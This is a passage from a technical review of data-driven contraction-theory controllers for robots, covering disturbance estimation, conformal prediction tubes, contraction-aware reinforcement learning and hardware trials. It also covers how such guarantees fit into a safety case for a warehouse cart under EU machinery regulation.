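The method was tested on a simulated system with three state variables and three unknown constants. Without adaptation, the system became unstable and the simulation had to be stopped after two seconds. With adaptation, the state converged to the origin, and using known limits on the constants cut the peak error at two seconds by a third. The obvious way for the method to fail is a wrong choice of φ.

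### Estimating the disturbance directly

In *Guaranteed Nonlinear Tracking in the Presence of DNN-Learned Dynamics With Contraction Metrics*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2021) do not require the known functions φ. They assume that f and B are known and that the residual is matched, with known bounds on its size and Lipschitz constant.

A predictor runs the model alongside the robot and compares the predicted state with the measured one at the end of each sampling interval of length T. When T is small, the difference divided by T is close to the average residual. After the first interval, the estimation error has an upper bound that goes to zero as T does. A neural network supplies the learned part of the residual, and a low-pass filter can smooth the estimate of the rest.

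The controller then computes the smallest correction that makes the energy shrink at rate λ for every residual within the error bound δ̄ of the estimate. This gives exponential convergence with the original λ and R, even if the network is inaccurate. The reference must leave enough motor power to cancel the disturbance and correct the tracking error.

Zhao and colleagues simulated a planar drone on three flights around obstacles, starting each one 2 meters from the planned start. Under their controller, the drone converged to its reference with no network, with a network trained on nine flights, and with one trained on samples of the true disturbance. In the flight they used for comparison, an ordinary CCM controller strayed far from its reference unless the network was good, and it sometimes hit an obstacle. An adaptive controller with quadratic polynomials for φ tracked poorly with the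 network from nine flights, probably because the polynomials could not represent the network's error. A good network still made flights more efficient and improved tolerance of delayed commands.

To guarantee δ̄ = 0.1, the formula requires a sampling interval of at most 2.04 × 10⁻⁷ seconds. Zhao and colleagues used 0.002 seconds, about 10,000 times as long, because this was short enough in simulation. Sensor noise makes the theoretical value unrealistic. An error of 0.01 m/s in a velocity reading becomes an acceleration error of 5 m/s² when divided by 0.002 seconds, and about 49,000 m/s² when divided by the theoretical interval.

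Exact convergence also requires abrupt commands. However close the robot is to its reference, the correction must be large enough to offset a possible error of δ̄ in either direction. With a single state variable, the command therefore jumps by at least 2δ̄ when the tracking error changes sign, but the published proof treats the command as continuous. A smoothed command would strain the motors less but would only bring the robot to within a small tube around the reference. Zhao and colleagues leave unmatched residuals and hardware tests to future work.

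### Assuming that the next run resembles earlier ones

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the residual with an assumption about the runs. Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to construct what they call a probabilistically robust control invariant tube. They assume f and B are known but allow the residual to be any smooth function of the state and input.

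First they train a predictor of the residual, and the controller subtracts the matched part of the prediction. They then do calibration runs with this controller and record the largest remaining residual in each run, which includes prediction errors and everything the inputs cannot cancel. Conformal prediction uses these values to set a threshold s that bounds the largest remaining residual in the next run with probability at least 1 − α. The earlier tube formula then gives a radius of Rs/λ. Because s bounds the maximum over time, the probability applies to the whole run.

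The key condition is that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs drawn from the same distribution satisfy this condition. The controller affects that distribution, so runs collected with a different controller can't be used for calibration.

A less obvious problem is that the planner uses the tube to keep references away from obstacles, so the new references no longer follow the distribution that produced the tube. Wei and colleagues suggest splitting the calibration data, using one part to size the tube for planning and the other to recalibrate it. This works only if the second set of runs follows references planned with the tube. If the residuals in those runs are larger, the tube was too narrow, and the engineer has to widen it and collect new runs.

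One test used a simulated system with three state variables, 1,260 training runs and 540 calibration runs. Some entries of the true input matrix were half as large as the model's. The state stayed inside the tube in 237 of 245 test runs, or 96.7%, against a target of 95%. When the controller did not compensate for the residual, most runs left the tube. A simulated planar aircraft stayed inside its tube in all 10 runs, but a tube that holds only 90% of runs would contain all 10 about one time in three.

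The threshold s limits the size of the residual but not its slope, so two runs inside the tube may still drift apart, as in the ripple example. The guarantee also covers only runs of up to 10 seconds, the length of the calibration runs.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates over a distribution of planning problems to bound how far the true trajectory can deviate from the model's, then tightens the planner's constraints by that amount. Any control sequence that solves the stricter problem on the model also solves the original problem on the real system with the chosen probability.

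D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, also allow for a metric that is not valid everywhere. They work in discrete time with known dynamics and unknown noise. Let V_k be the length of the tracking error after k steps, ρ the factor by which it should shrink at each step, Δ_k any shortfall in that shrinkage, and n_k the length of the noise. Then

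V_{k+1} ≤ ρV_k + Δ_k + n_k.

D'Silva and Tsukamoto use conformal prediction to bound the accumulated shortfall and noise, which gives an ellipsoid around each reference state. Their weighted version tolerates calibration data that differ from the real runs, but the failure probability rises with the difference. They acknowledge that in practice nobody can know in advance how much it will rise.

They flew a Crazyflie, a small research drone, through a set of obstacles 15 times for 7.5 seconds each, and it always stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids. The target was a 90% chance of staying inside, and a controller that did so on exactly 90% of flights would still pass all 15 about one time in five. The formal guarantee applies to each time step separately, so the chance of leaving an ellipsoid at some point in a flight may exceed 10%. They calibrated with 20 noise sequences drawn from a Gaussian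 distribution fitted to earlier trial flights.

The published score weights the steps in the wrong order. Expanding the inequality gives the latest terms a weight of 1 and earlier ones weights of ρ, ρ² and so on, but the score weights step i by ρⁱ. Runs start exactly on the reference, where there is no shortfall, so the score gives little weight to the later steps, where the metric may fail. Reversing the weights fixes this. Until then, the flights are good evidence that the controller tracks well, but they do not test the theorem.

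### Designing from data with a known input matrix

If the robot has at least as many independent inputs as state variables, every residual is matched. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) uses this to stabilize a system whose drift f is entirely unknown. The method requires B to be known and its rank to equal the number of state variables.

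Few robots meet this condition. A wheeled base that can move in any direction and accepts velocity commands might, but the car and the drone do not. An arm with a motor at every joint also fails to meet it if the state includes joint velocities, because the arm then has twice as many state variables as motors.

The method learns f from noisy measurements with a Gaussian process. This requires a known upper bound on a norm of f that roughly measures how large and how wiggly f is. The Gaussian process then yields a bound ē on the size of the model error and a bound L_e on the error's Lipschitz constant.

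To keep the robot in a safe set, where some function h(x) is positive, they use the transformed state

z = (x − x_c)/h(x),

where x_c is a point inside the set. At the boundary h is zero and z becomes infinite, so the robot remains safe as long as z stays bounded. The distance between two states is ‖z − z′‖, which corresponds to the contraction metric M = JᵀJ with J = ∂z/∂x. The transformation requires that no ray from x_c leaves the set and enters it again, so a disk is allowed but a ring is not.

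The controller subtracts the learned drift and pulls z toward zero with gain λ, while an external input can steer it elsewhere. A first condition on the gains keeps z bounded. Trajectories converge at a positive rate κ if

κ = λ − (L_J L_ψ L_e + H_J ē + λ_d L_N) > 0.

The first term in brackets is the slope of the model error times the most that the transformation and its inverse can stretch distances. It corresponds to R‖J‖ in the previous section. The second term appears because the metric varies with the state, and the third comes from an extra damping term with gain λ_d. None of them depends on λ, so a high enough gain λ always satisfies the condition. However, the theorem does not account for the input limits of real motors.

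The result is incremental input-to-state stability, which bounds the distance between two trajectories by a decaying term plus a term that depends on the difference between their inputs. Two trajectories with the same external input therefore converge. An earlier design by some of the same researchers bounded the model error separately for each trajectory, so its bound on the distance never shrank to zero. The new proof bounds the difference between the two errors by a constant L_e times the distance between the states, so this difference goes to zero as the trajectories converge.

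Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with two state variables each, using 1,500 noisy samples and a confidence of at least 0.998. For one of them, a Van der Pol oscillator, the terms in brackets reduced the rate by almost three quarters, from λ = 2 to κ = 0.55. The error bounds held for all 200 datasets tested. But they took the limit on the norm of f from the simulated equations, and on a real robot the engineer would have to justify that number some other way.

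Another option is to assume that the dynamics are polynomial. Sangeerth and colleagues cite a method from *Certified learning of incremental ISS controllers for unknown nonlinear polynomial dynamics* (Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei, 2025), which designs an incrementally stabilizing controller from trajectory data. Sangeerth and colleagues say that the method applies only to polynomial dynamics and does not keep the robot in a safe set. The polynomial assumption helps because it reduces an unknown function to a list of coefficients. A cubic in three variables has only 20 per equation, so it cannot have fine ripples between the data points. Sines, cosines and most contact forces are not exactly polynomial.

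### What each method requires and proves

| Method | What must be known | What is proved | Probability | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizable model fitting | Samples of x, u and ẋ | The fitted model has a CCM | None for the robot | States where the fitted model satisfies the conditions |
| Trusted-region tube | Noiseless samples of the true dynamics, and a residual that is smooth near them | The robot stays in its tube | 0.975 per estimated constant, about 0.88 for the car | Plans inside the trusted domain, for their duration |
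| Adaptive control | f, B and the functions φ, with the residual at most one integration from the input | The tracking error goes to zero, without a fixed rate | Not probabilistic | Wherever the metric is valid |
| Disturbance estimation | f, B and limits on the size and slope of a matched residual | The tracking error decays exponentially | Not probabilistic, but requires very fast sampling | A bounded region, with spare motor power |
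| Conformal tube | f, B and exchangeable calibration runs | The robot stays in its tube | At least 1 − α for a whole run | Runs like those in calibration and no longer |
| Conformal ellipsoids, with the score corrected | The model, noise samples and a limit on the shift between calibration and use | The state lies in its ellipsoid | A chosen level at each time step | References close to the calibration distribution |
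| Gaussian process with a known input matrix | B, with as many independent inputs as state variables, and a limit on the norm of f | The robot stays safe, and trajectories with equal inputs converge | At least (1 − ε)ⁿ for n state variables | A chosen closed region inside the safe set |

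## Using contraction in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. After each step, the simulator or robot returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Reinforcement learning does not require equations for the dynamics, which makes it attractive when the dynamics are partly unknown. But a high total reward does not prove that the robot will converge to its reference.

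Contraction can enter this process through the reward, through a penalty added to the training loss, or through a filter that corrects the policy's commands before they reach the motors. The reward and the penalty act only during training, while the filter works as the robot runs. (A further option is to restrict the policy network itself. Song, Slotine and Pham (2024), in *Stable modular control via contraction theory for reinforcement learning*, split the controller into modules and derive linear constraints on how each network responds to its inputs. These can be as simple as fixing the signs of some weights.)

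### A reward that contains the metric

CARL, the method that Cho and colleagues compared with C3M on datasets of different coverage, puts the metric in the reward. Training has four steps:

1. Fit a model. Two networks learn f and B from samples of x, u and ẋ.
2. Train a metric generator. For each state, this network outputs a Gaussian distribution over metrics instead of a single one. Its loss contains C3M's contraction and CCM terms, evaluated with the learned model and the current policy. It also has an entropy bonus, which keeps the distribution broad while rewards are low.
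3. Freeze the generator and train the policy for several updates. The main part of the reward is 1/(1 + eᵀMe), where e = x − x* is the tracking error. A small entropy bonus keeps the policy exploring.
4. Update the generator once, freeze it again and return to the policy. Every change to the metric changes the reward, so the policy needs time to adapt.

The policy has the same form as C3M's controller, but its networks also receive the next few reference states. Cho and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

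The reward is 1 on the reference trajectory, 0.5 where eᵀMe = 1, and close to 0 far from the reference. It measures the size of the error, not whether the contraction inequality holds. Any positive definite M gives the maximum reward only at zero error, so a policy can learn to track well even if M is not a valid contraction metric. In *Contraction Actor-Critic* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Cho and colleagues report that a reward based directly on the contraction condition made training unstable.

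A good metric still helps by making the reward for a correction arrive sooner. With M = I, a car that turns back toward its line loses reward at first because the turn adds heading error. Under a valid contraction metric, some policy can reduce the measured error from the start.

The simulations partly support this. Ordinary PPO with M = I had about 46% more tracking error than CARL on the car and about 70% more on the planar drone. On the neural lander and the quadrotor, CARL's advantage was small and the confidence intervals overlapped. The random metric seems to matter less, since a deterministic generator raised the mean error by at most 17%, and the intervals overlapped on all four robots.

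### Convergence and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Cho and colleagues prove that for any such γ, the error under the optimal policy goes to zero. They assume that at least one contracting policy exists, under which the squared distance C to the reference falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). The optimal policy must collect at least as much reward as this one, which it can't do if its error persists.

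A second theorem promises exponential convergence, but only if

γ < e^(2λΔt) − 1,

where Δt is the time step. At 10 steps per second and λ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.105. At 20 steps per second it is about 0.051. Training used γ = 0.99, which would satisfy the condition only with steps longer than about 0.69 seconds, whereas the robots received commands 10 or 20 times a second.

Even 0.105 is optimistic. The λ in the formula is really the rate at which 1 − reward shrinks, which is slower because the reward flattens out for large errors. At squared distance C it is roughly λ/(1 + C), so C = 1 already halves the limit.

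With γ = 0.105, a reward two steps ahead counts for about 1% of an immediate one. Such heavy discounting conflicts with the method's purpose, which is long-term optimality with stability guarantees according to the research group's notice, LIRA's *Our paper on contraction-aware RL was accepted to T-RO!* (2026). It also contrasts with the usual result that stability is assured when γ is close enough to 1. Discounting can make the optimal feedback for a linear system unstable, according to *Discounted LQR* (2025), which gives this result.

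If some policy can shrink the cost at every step, a policy that looks only one step ahead will shrink it too. But in a general linear problem, the cost may have to rise before it falls, so such a policy can go wrong.

The threshold is in fact unnecessary. Let c = 1 − reward, ignoring the entropy bonus, and let q < 1 be the factor by which the contracting policy shrinks c at each step. Its total discounted cost is at most c/(1 − γq). The optimal policy's total, V, can't be larger, so

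c ≥ (1 − γq)V.

After one step, the remaining total is V′ = (V − c)/γ. Substituting the inequality gives V′ ≤ qV, so V shrinks by at least the factor q each time. And since c is never larger than V, after k steps

c_k ≤ qᵏ c₀/(1 − γq).

The convergence is exponential for every γ below 1, but with some overshoot. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.5 and 10 steps per second, the factor 1/(1 − γq) is about 9.6 for small errors. The distance under the metric, which is the square root of C, may therefore grow at first by a factor of about 3.1. A discount below the published threshold rules out this initial growth.

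The proof assumes an exactly optimal policy and a fixed metric, but PPO finds only an approximate optimum, and CARL's metric is random and changes during training. The result also guarantees convergence only to the reference x*. Two neighboring trajectories both approach x*, but the gap between them need not shrink from the start or stay in proportion to its initial size, as incremental exponential stability requires.

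### A robustness bound that any bounded error satisfies

A third theorem allows for model error. Its probabilistic step comes from Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, who bound the model error throughout a run by a conformal threshold Q. Under the contracting policy, the distance √C then settles below

b = √m₂ Q/λ.

From this, Cho and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy satisfies √(C₁ + … + C_κ)/κ ≤ b as the number of steps κ goes to infinity. But the left side goes to zero for any policy whose error stays bounded, so the bound holds even for a robot that never gets any closer to its reference. For example, if the squared distance stays at 100, the sum after 10,000 steps is 1 million. Its square root is 1,000, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.1.

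Dividing by √κ instead gives the root-mean-square distance, which is 10 in this example. The proof supports this corrected version if the optimal policy has no more total squared error than the contracting one. Cho and colleagues assume this, but it doesn't follow from maximizing the reward, which discounts later errors and flattens out for large ones.

The limit κ → ∞ is also a problem, because Hsu and Tsukamoto's guarantee covers only a finite time. The calibration runs behind the guarantee also stop being valid when the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles this by calculating how much each policy update can shift the data and widening the margin to match. For CARL, the simplest remedy is to finish training, freeze the policy and then collect calibration runs with it, as Wei and colleagues do for their controller.

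### Trials on wheels, wings and legs

Cho and colleagues tested CARL, C3M and PPO on three physical robots. For each robot, they recorded 26 trajectories. They used 20 to fit a model and train the policies, five to choose the best version of each policy, and one as the test reference. Each policy then followed the test reference from five starting positions.

| Robot | States, inputs | Drift in the model | Commands | Result |
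|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot3, two-wheeled | 3, 2 | None | 10 per second for 20 s | CARL had the lowest error, PPO jittered and C3M lost the path |
| Flapper Drone, flapping-wing | 10, 4 | Yes | 20 per second for up to 30 s | All had large errors, but CARL had the lowest and completed the most of the path |
| Jethexa, six-legged | 23, 18 | None | 20 per second for 30 s | CARL had the lowest error, PPO was smoother but less accurate, and several C3M runs diverged |

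The Flapper Drone runs ended early if the drone left a safety area, which happened sooner with C3M and PPO than with CARL. On the Jethexa, training CARL took only 8% longer than C3M and 18% longer than PPO.

The results are encouraging evidence of performance. CARL came first on three very different machines without domain randomization, the common practice of varying the simulator during training to prepare a policy for the real world. PPO is the more informative comparison because it received the same preview of the reference and differed mainly in using M = I. But each robot followed only one test path, and five runs are too few for a strong statistical claim. If a sixth run on the same path were exchangeable with them, the probability that its error stayed below the largest of the five would be only 5/6. Cho and colleagues list a comparison with well-tuned classical controllers as future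 work.

C3M's failures are harder to interpret. The TurtleBot and Jethexa models have zero drift and fewer inputs than states, so neither can have a CCM. C3M trains its controller on a loss that includes condition C1, which these models cannot meet. CARL applies C1 only to its metric, and its policy can still learn from the resulting reward.

The trials therefore provide no evidence of a proven contraction rate. On the TurtleBot and the Jethexa, a contracting policy might still exist for paths on which the robot never stops, but the theorems assume such a policy and give no method for finding it. The Flapper Drone's model does have drift, so a contraction metric is possible. However, direct commands were unreliable on that robot, so the software used the model to turn each command into a target position and heading for the drone's onboard controller. The control loop used in flight therefore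 differs from the one in the contraction condition.

### A penalty for a quadruped's policy

ContractionPPO, by Zinage and colleagues, adds a contraction penalty to the loss. They used it to train a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to hold a handstand on a moving platform. The policy receives joint angles and outputs target angles, which a simple feedback controller follows at 200 updates per second. A second network, which outputs the metric, also receives the body's position and velocity. These are available in the simulator but not to the policy on the robot. The deployed robot doesn't need them because it doesn't use the metric. Training with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel took about two hours.

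With V = eᵀMe, the penalty is

max(0, V̇/V + α + ε),

where α is the required decay rate of V and ε is a safety margin. Further penalties keep the eigenvalues of M within limits. Since V is a squared distance, the distance itself decays at α/2. The published disturbance bound uses α instead, so its tube is half as wide as it should be.

The penalty checks the inequality only in the direction of the current error e, while contraction requires it in every direction. The target is also unusual because its joint angles are the policy's own outputs, not a reference chosen in advance. A small e therefore shows only that the joints are close to the angles the policy outputs.

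Zinage and colleagues also derive a bound meant to extend the guarantee from simulation to the real robot. They divide the contraction inequality by the metric and bound the largest eigenvalue of the result by a sum of norms. These norms cover the slope of the dynamics, changes in the input matrix, the slope of the policy and the rate at which the metric changes. Spectral normalization limits the slopes of the two networks. They then subtract α and conclude that the system contracts if the total is negative.

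The published test has a minus sign in front of α, but it should have a plus sign, as in the inequality and in the proof until the last step. With the minus sign, the test gets easier to pass as the required rate increases, and it can pass unstable systems. For ẋ = x with M = 1 and no control, the sum of norms is 2. Choosing α = 3 gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the test certifies contraction although all trajectories diverge from each other.

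With the sign corrected, the test can never pass, because it adds a positive α to norms, which are never negative. Taking the norm of the closed-loop term discards the negative eigenvalues that make a stable system contract. A usable bound would keep the sign of that term and take norms only of the errors. It would also need the size and slope of the difference between the simulator and the robot. The margin ε is supposed to cover this difference, but the analysis doesn't calculate ε from it. The theorem also assumes smooth dynamics, but a foot striking a platform changes the robot's velocity almost instantly.

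The experimental evidence for ContractionPPO is much stronger than the proof. Zinage and colleagues compared ContractionPPO with ordinary PPO and two other learning methods, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) and TumblerNet, over 2,500 episodes with five levels of platform motion. ContractionPPO failed far less often than the others, although the paper reports the failure rates inconsistently. Its table gives 0% for ContractionPPO, 20% for RMA, 99% for PPO and 100% for TumblerNet, and the project page repeats these figures. The paper's text gives 10% for ContractionPPO, 38% for RMA and 89% for PPO.

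Fixing M = I raised its failure rate to 100%, so the learned metric seems to be essential. Since changing the metric changed the outcome so much, the penalty presumably affects the policy as well as the metric. However, the published loss writes the penalty as a function of the metric's parameters alone, which would mean it could not improve the policy.

On hardware, the robot held its handstand within a circle of radius 0.8 meters in winds of 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 meters per second, although training included no wind. Zinage and colleagues ran the wind tests only with ContractionPPO, so it is unclear how much of this robustness comes from the penalty. Staying inside a circle shows only that the error is bounded. A test of contraction would start the robot from several poses under the same conditions and measure how fast the runs approach each other. There is no published rate to compare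 with that measurement.

### A filter on a hydraulic actuator's commands

Training directly on hardware carries a more immediate risk, because an exploring policy can damage the machine. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* uses a learned metric to correct dangerous commands as they occur. On the test bench, a hydraulic cylinder pushes against a stiff spring. A conventional controller regulates the force, and the policy adjusts the controller's proportional gain K_p and integral gain K_i.

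The filter adds the smallest correction Δu that satisfies

2vᵀMBΔu ≤ −vᵀ(Ṁ + FᵀM + MF + 2λM)v,

where F is the closed-loop Jacobian without the correction. If the existing command already satisfies the inequality, Δu is zero. There is only one input, so the calculation takes a single division. The researchers set λ to a low value, 0.1, so that the filter would leave stable commands alone.

The state has eight variables, including forces, pressures and the piston's position, but v is zero except for the force error. The filter therefore checks only one diagonal entry of an 8-by-8 matrix. That entry can be negative while displacements in other directions grow. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix with −1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere has an eigenvalue of +1. The metric is also more of an instability detector than a certificate, because its training loss pushes the contraction expression below zero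 on trajectories from stable controllers and above zero on trajectories from unstable ones.

The filter worked well as a detector at moderate gains. The researchers drew K_p at random between −40 and 40 and K_i between −5 and 5, which made the unfiltered system unstable. With the filter on, the system stayed stable, and the average correction was 0.3% of the maximum command. With a controller already known to be stable, the filter made no measurable change.

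However, the inequality did not hold at every time step. For the unstable controller, the share of steps that violated it apparently fell from about 75% to 37.5%. The paper says the condition was "verified" at these steps, but the share is close to zero for the stable controller, so the figures must count violations. The average value of the expression fell from 0.24 to −0.05. The filter kept the machine stable in these tests, but it did not enforce the condition at every step, so the stated rate of 0.1 is not guaranteed.

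When K_p exceeded 100, the filter could no longer prevent instability. The researchers attribute this mainly to sensor noise, because the metric's training data contained little of it. They also suggest that the filter may have been too slow at 100 updates per second. This is plausible because in the ideal model the force error changes at a rate of K_p times its size, so at K_p = 100 its time constant is 0.01 seconds, the same as the interval between updates. If the update rate was too slow, adding noise to the training data would not fix it.

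They therefore restricted the policy to K_p between 15 and 90 and K_i between 5 and 15, where the upper limits are the gains of the controller they already knew to be stable. Within this range, the filter reduced oscillation and chattering during 160 training episodes on the hardware, but the gain limits probably provided much of the safety.

Training on the real actuator modestly improved tracking. For sinusoidal forces with an amplitude of 300 newtons at 1 to 2 cycles per second, the hardware-trained policy had a root-mean-square error 12% to 14% lower than a policy trained only in simulation. At 2 cycles per second, its error was 11.3 newtons, against 13.0 for both the simulation-trained policy and a controller with fixed gains. At 0.5 cycles per second, the fixed-gain controller did best, with an error of 3.3 newtons against 5.5 for the hardware-trained policy.

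## Stating the guarantee in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The engineer splits a safety claim into smaller claims, states the assumptions behind each one and supplies the evidence. *Road vehicles*, a document on AI in vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), similarly covers the evidence needed for "an assurance argument for the overall safety of the system".

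"This controller is certified stable" is too vague a claim for a safety case because it doesn't specify where the controller is stable, how fast errors shrink, how wrong the model may be, or which references the robot may follow.

### A precise claim for one robot

Consider a delivery cart that drives along warehouse aisles and has the dynamics of the four-variable car. Suppose its designers have proved the contraction inequality for speeds between 1 and 2 meters per second and tracking errors up to 0.4, with a rate λ of 0.5 per second and eigenvalues of M between 0.1 and 10. The overshoot R is then 10 and the tube factor R/λ is 20, so a residual of at most 0.02 m/s gives a tube with a radius of 0.4 meters. A precise claim would be:

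If the reference satisfies the model's equations at speeds between 1.4 and 1.6 m/s, and the cart starts within 0.04 of the reference, then with probability at least 95% the cart stays within 0.4 of it for a run of up to ten minutes.

| Part of the claim | Value for the cart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Speeds of 1 to 2 m/s, errors up to 0.4 | A proof of the inequality over the whole region |
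| Rate and overshoot | 0.5 per second and 10 | The same proof, with bounds on the eigenvalues of M |
| Residual | At most 0.02 | Calibration runs on the real cart |
| Probability | 95% for each run | A conformal threshold from those runs |
| References | Feasible for the model, at 1.4 to 1.6 m/s | A check in the planner that rejects all others |

The range of reference speeds is narrow because the tube applies to every state variable. The cart's speed must stay between 1 and 2 m/s, even though it may differ from the reference by up to 0.4 m/s. Its heading may be off by up to 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees.

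The proof in the first row is the hardest evidence to get. Sun and colleagues checked this car only for errors up to 0.1, at a rate of 0.1 per second. If a cart has a 95% chance of staying in its tube on each run and makes 40 runs a day, it could leave the tube twice a day on average, so something else has to protect people.

### From the tube to a safety margin

To keep the reference far enough from obstacles, the planner has to add several other distances to the tube's radius:

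| Reason for the margin | Distance |
|---|---|
| Tube radius | 0.40 m |
| Constant error in the estimated position | 0.05 m |
| Planner checks for collisions only every 10 cm along the path | 0.05 m |
| Distance from the cart's center to its farthest corner | 0.40 m |
| Required clearance to obstacles | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.00 m |

The cart therefore needs an aisle at least 2 meters wide. Half the cart's width would not be enough for the fourth row, because the cart may be turned by up to 23 degrees.

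Other errors add to the residual, so the factor of 20 multiplies them. A constant position error doesn't, since the car's dynamics are the same everywhere on the floor. But at 2 m/s, a constant heading error of 0.01 radians produces an apparent sideways slip of 0.02 m/s. If the residual is already 0.02 m/s, this doubles the tube's radius to 0.8 meters. Similarly, if the planner's reference violates the model's equations by 0.01 m/s, the radius grows by 0.2 meters.

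### When the tube is too wide

In an aisle 1.5 meters wide, the other items in the table leave only 0.15 meters for the tube. With the same residual, R/λ can be at most 7.5. At λ = 0.5, the overshoot R can then be at most 3.75, so the largest eigenvalue of M can be at most about 14 times the smallest, instead of 100 times. A metric that meets this limit may exist only at a lower contraction rate λ, which would widen the tube again.

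Sometimes a better calculation is enough. The overshoot R allows for the worst direction in the whole state space, which may be heading or speed, while the aisle limits only position. If w is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of the position block of W, the position error is at most √w times the distance under the metric. The tube's radius in position is then

√(m₂w) ε/λ.

With m₂ = 10 and w = 2.5, this is 0.2 meters, half the original value, without retraining. The cart could then use aisles 1.6 meters wide.

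Measured errors also help to judge whether the radius is too large. If the cart never strays more than 5 centimeters in a thousand varied runs, a radius of 40 centimeters will exclude many aisles that the cart could probably use safely.

### Assumptions outside the theorem

A motor can't always deliver the correction the controller commands. With a feedback gain of 5 and an error of 0.4, the controller may command a correction of 2 m/s². If the motor delivers 0.1 m/s² less, the shortfall acts like a residual of 0.1, five times the limit on the residual. Engineers can test this by pushing the cart to the edge of its tube during the sharpest permitted turn. At run time, software can compare each command with the motor's limits and stop the cart if the commands exceed them for too long. Lopez, Tsukamoto and colleagues' tubes around the control input let the planner avoid references that could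 require more than the motor can deliver.

The theorem also assumes that the controller reacts instantly, but a real controller acts on a slightly old measurement and holds its command until the next update. If the tracking error changes at 0.2 per second, it changes by 0.004 in 20 milliseconds. A gain of 5 turns this into a command error of 0.02, which uses up the whole residual limit. Tests with added delay show how much the cart tolerates, and a watchdog timer can stop the cart when measurements are too old. Tsukamoto and colleagues cite extensions of contraction theory to discrete-time systems and to specific forms of delayed feedback. Each extension has its own conditions, which a controller trained without delay does not automatically meet.

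A wheel that hits a pallet, or a foot that lands, changes the robot's velocity almost instantly. The tutorial by Tsukamoto and colleagues also cites extensions to hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with jumps. Suppose each impact stretches the distance between two trajectories by at most a factor σ, and impacts are at least T seconds apart. The distance still shrinks overall if

σe^(−λT) < 1.

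With λ = 0.5 and σ = 2, T must exceed 1.4 seconds, which is too long for a robot that takes two steps per second. The calculation also assumes that both trajectories reach the impact at the same moment, which they rarely do. Engineers can test the cart on bumps and thresholds, and an accelerometer can detect impacts during use. After an impact, the claim applies again only if the tracking error is below 0.04, as it must be at the start of a run.

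Worn tires and heavy loads change the residual, so calibration runs with new tires and an empty cart do not represent a loaded cart six months later. Engineers should repeat the runs at maximum load and at the wear limit. A runtime monitor can compare the cart's actual movement over two seconds with the model's prediction. If each position reading is accurate to 1 centimeter, the monitor can measure the average residual to within 0.01 m/s. An alarm set at 0.01 m/s therefore detects any average residual above 0.02 m/s, but it also raises some false alarms. The monitor can miss short spikes, and it does not measure the residual's slope. For an unknown constant such as the payload, engineers could instead use Lopez and Slotine's adaptive controller, but it does not guarantee a convergence rate.

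The same monitor cannot detect a constant position error, because the predicted and measured movements still agree while the cart drives too close to a shelf. Markers at known points on the floor provide an independent check on its position. Contraction theory also covers some state estimators. Tsukamoto and colleagues cite results for nonlinear observers, the extended Kalman filter, and simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot builds a map while finding its position on it. They also note that when one contracting system feeds another, the combined system is also contracting, which helps in combining an estimator with a controller.

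Every monitor needs a safe response for when it detects a violation. Braking is the obvious response for the cart, but it takes the speed below 1 m/s, outside the verified region, so braking needs separate evidence that it is safe. Monitors can also be too slow, as may have happened with the hydraulic actuator's filter at high gains.

### Avoiding people and obstacles

A robot can converge exponentially to a path that hits a person. The margins above deal with shelves and walls, which stay in place.

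A person can walk into a path that was clear when the planner chose it. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the cart travels 1.4 meters before it stops. A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 meters in that time. However small the tube is, the cart's sensors must therefore detect people at least 3.3 meters away, before allowing for any clearance.

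A barrier function offers another safeguard. It is a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. A filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping

ḣ ≥ −αh,

for some positive constant α. As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For the cart, h has to include speed and heading as well as distance, because no command moves the position directly.

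The filter can conflict with the tracking controller. If the filter steers the cart around a person, the cart may leave its tube, and the simplest remedy is to plan a new reference from the cart's current state. The filter can also weaken incremental stability. Sangeerth and colleagues explain that a barrier filter may correct two trajectories differently, and that bounding the difference between the corrections by a constant can leave a permanent offset in the convergence bound. Their method avoids the offset but does not apply to the cart. They also point out that certificates combining Lyapunov and barrier functions require the target equilibrium to lie inside the safe set.

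### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes road vehicles and aeronautical products to the extent that other EU laws cover them, as well as machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. A warehouse cart sold in the EU would normally have to comply.

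The strictest procedure covers machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that a third party must assess safety components of this kind. Whether the cart's network belongs in this category depends partly on the safety case. The network probably performs a safety function if the designers rely on the tube to keep the cart away from people, but probably does not if they rely on a conventional scanner and brake instead.

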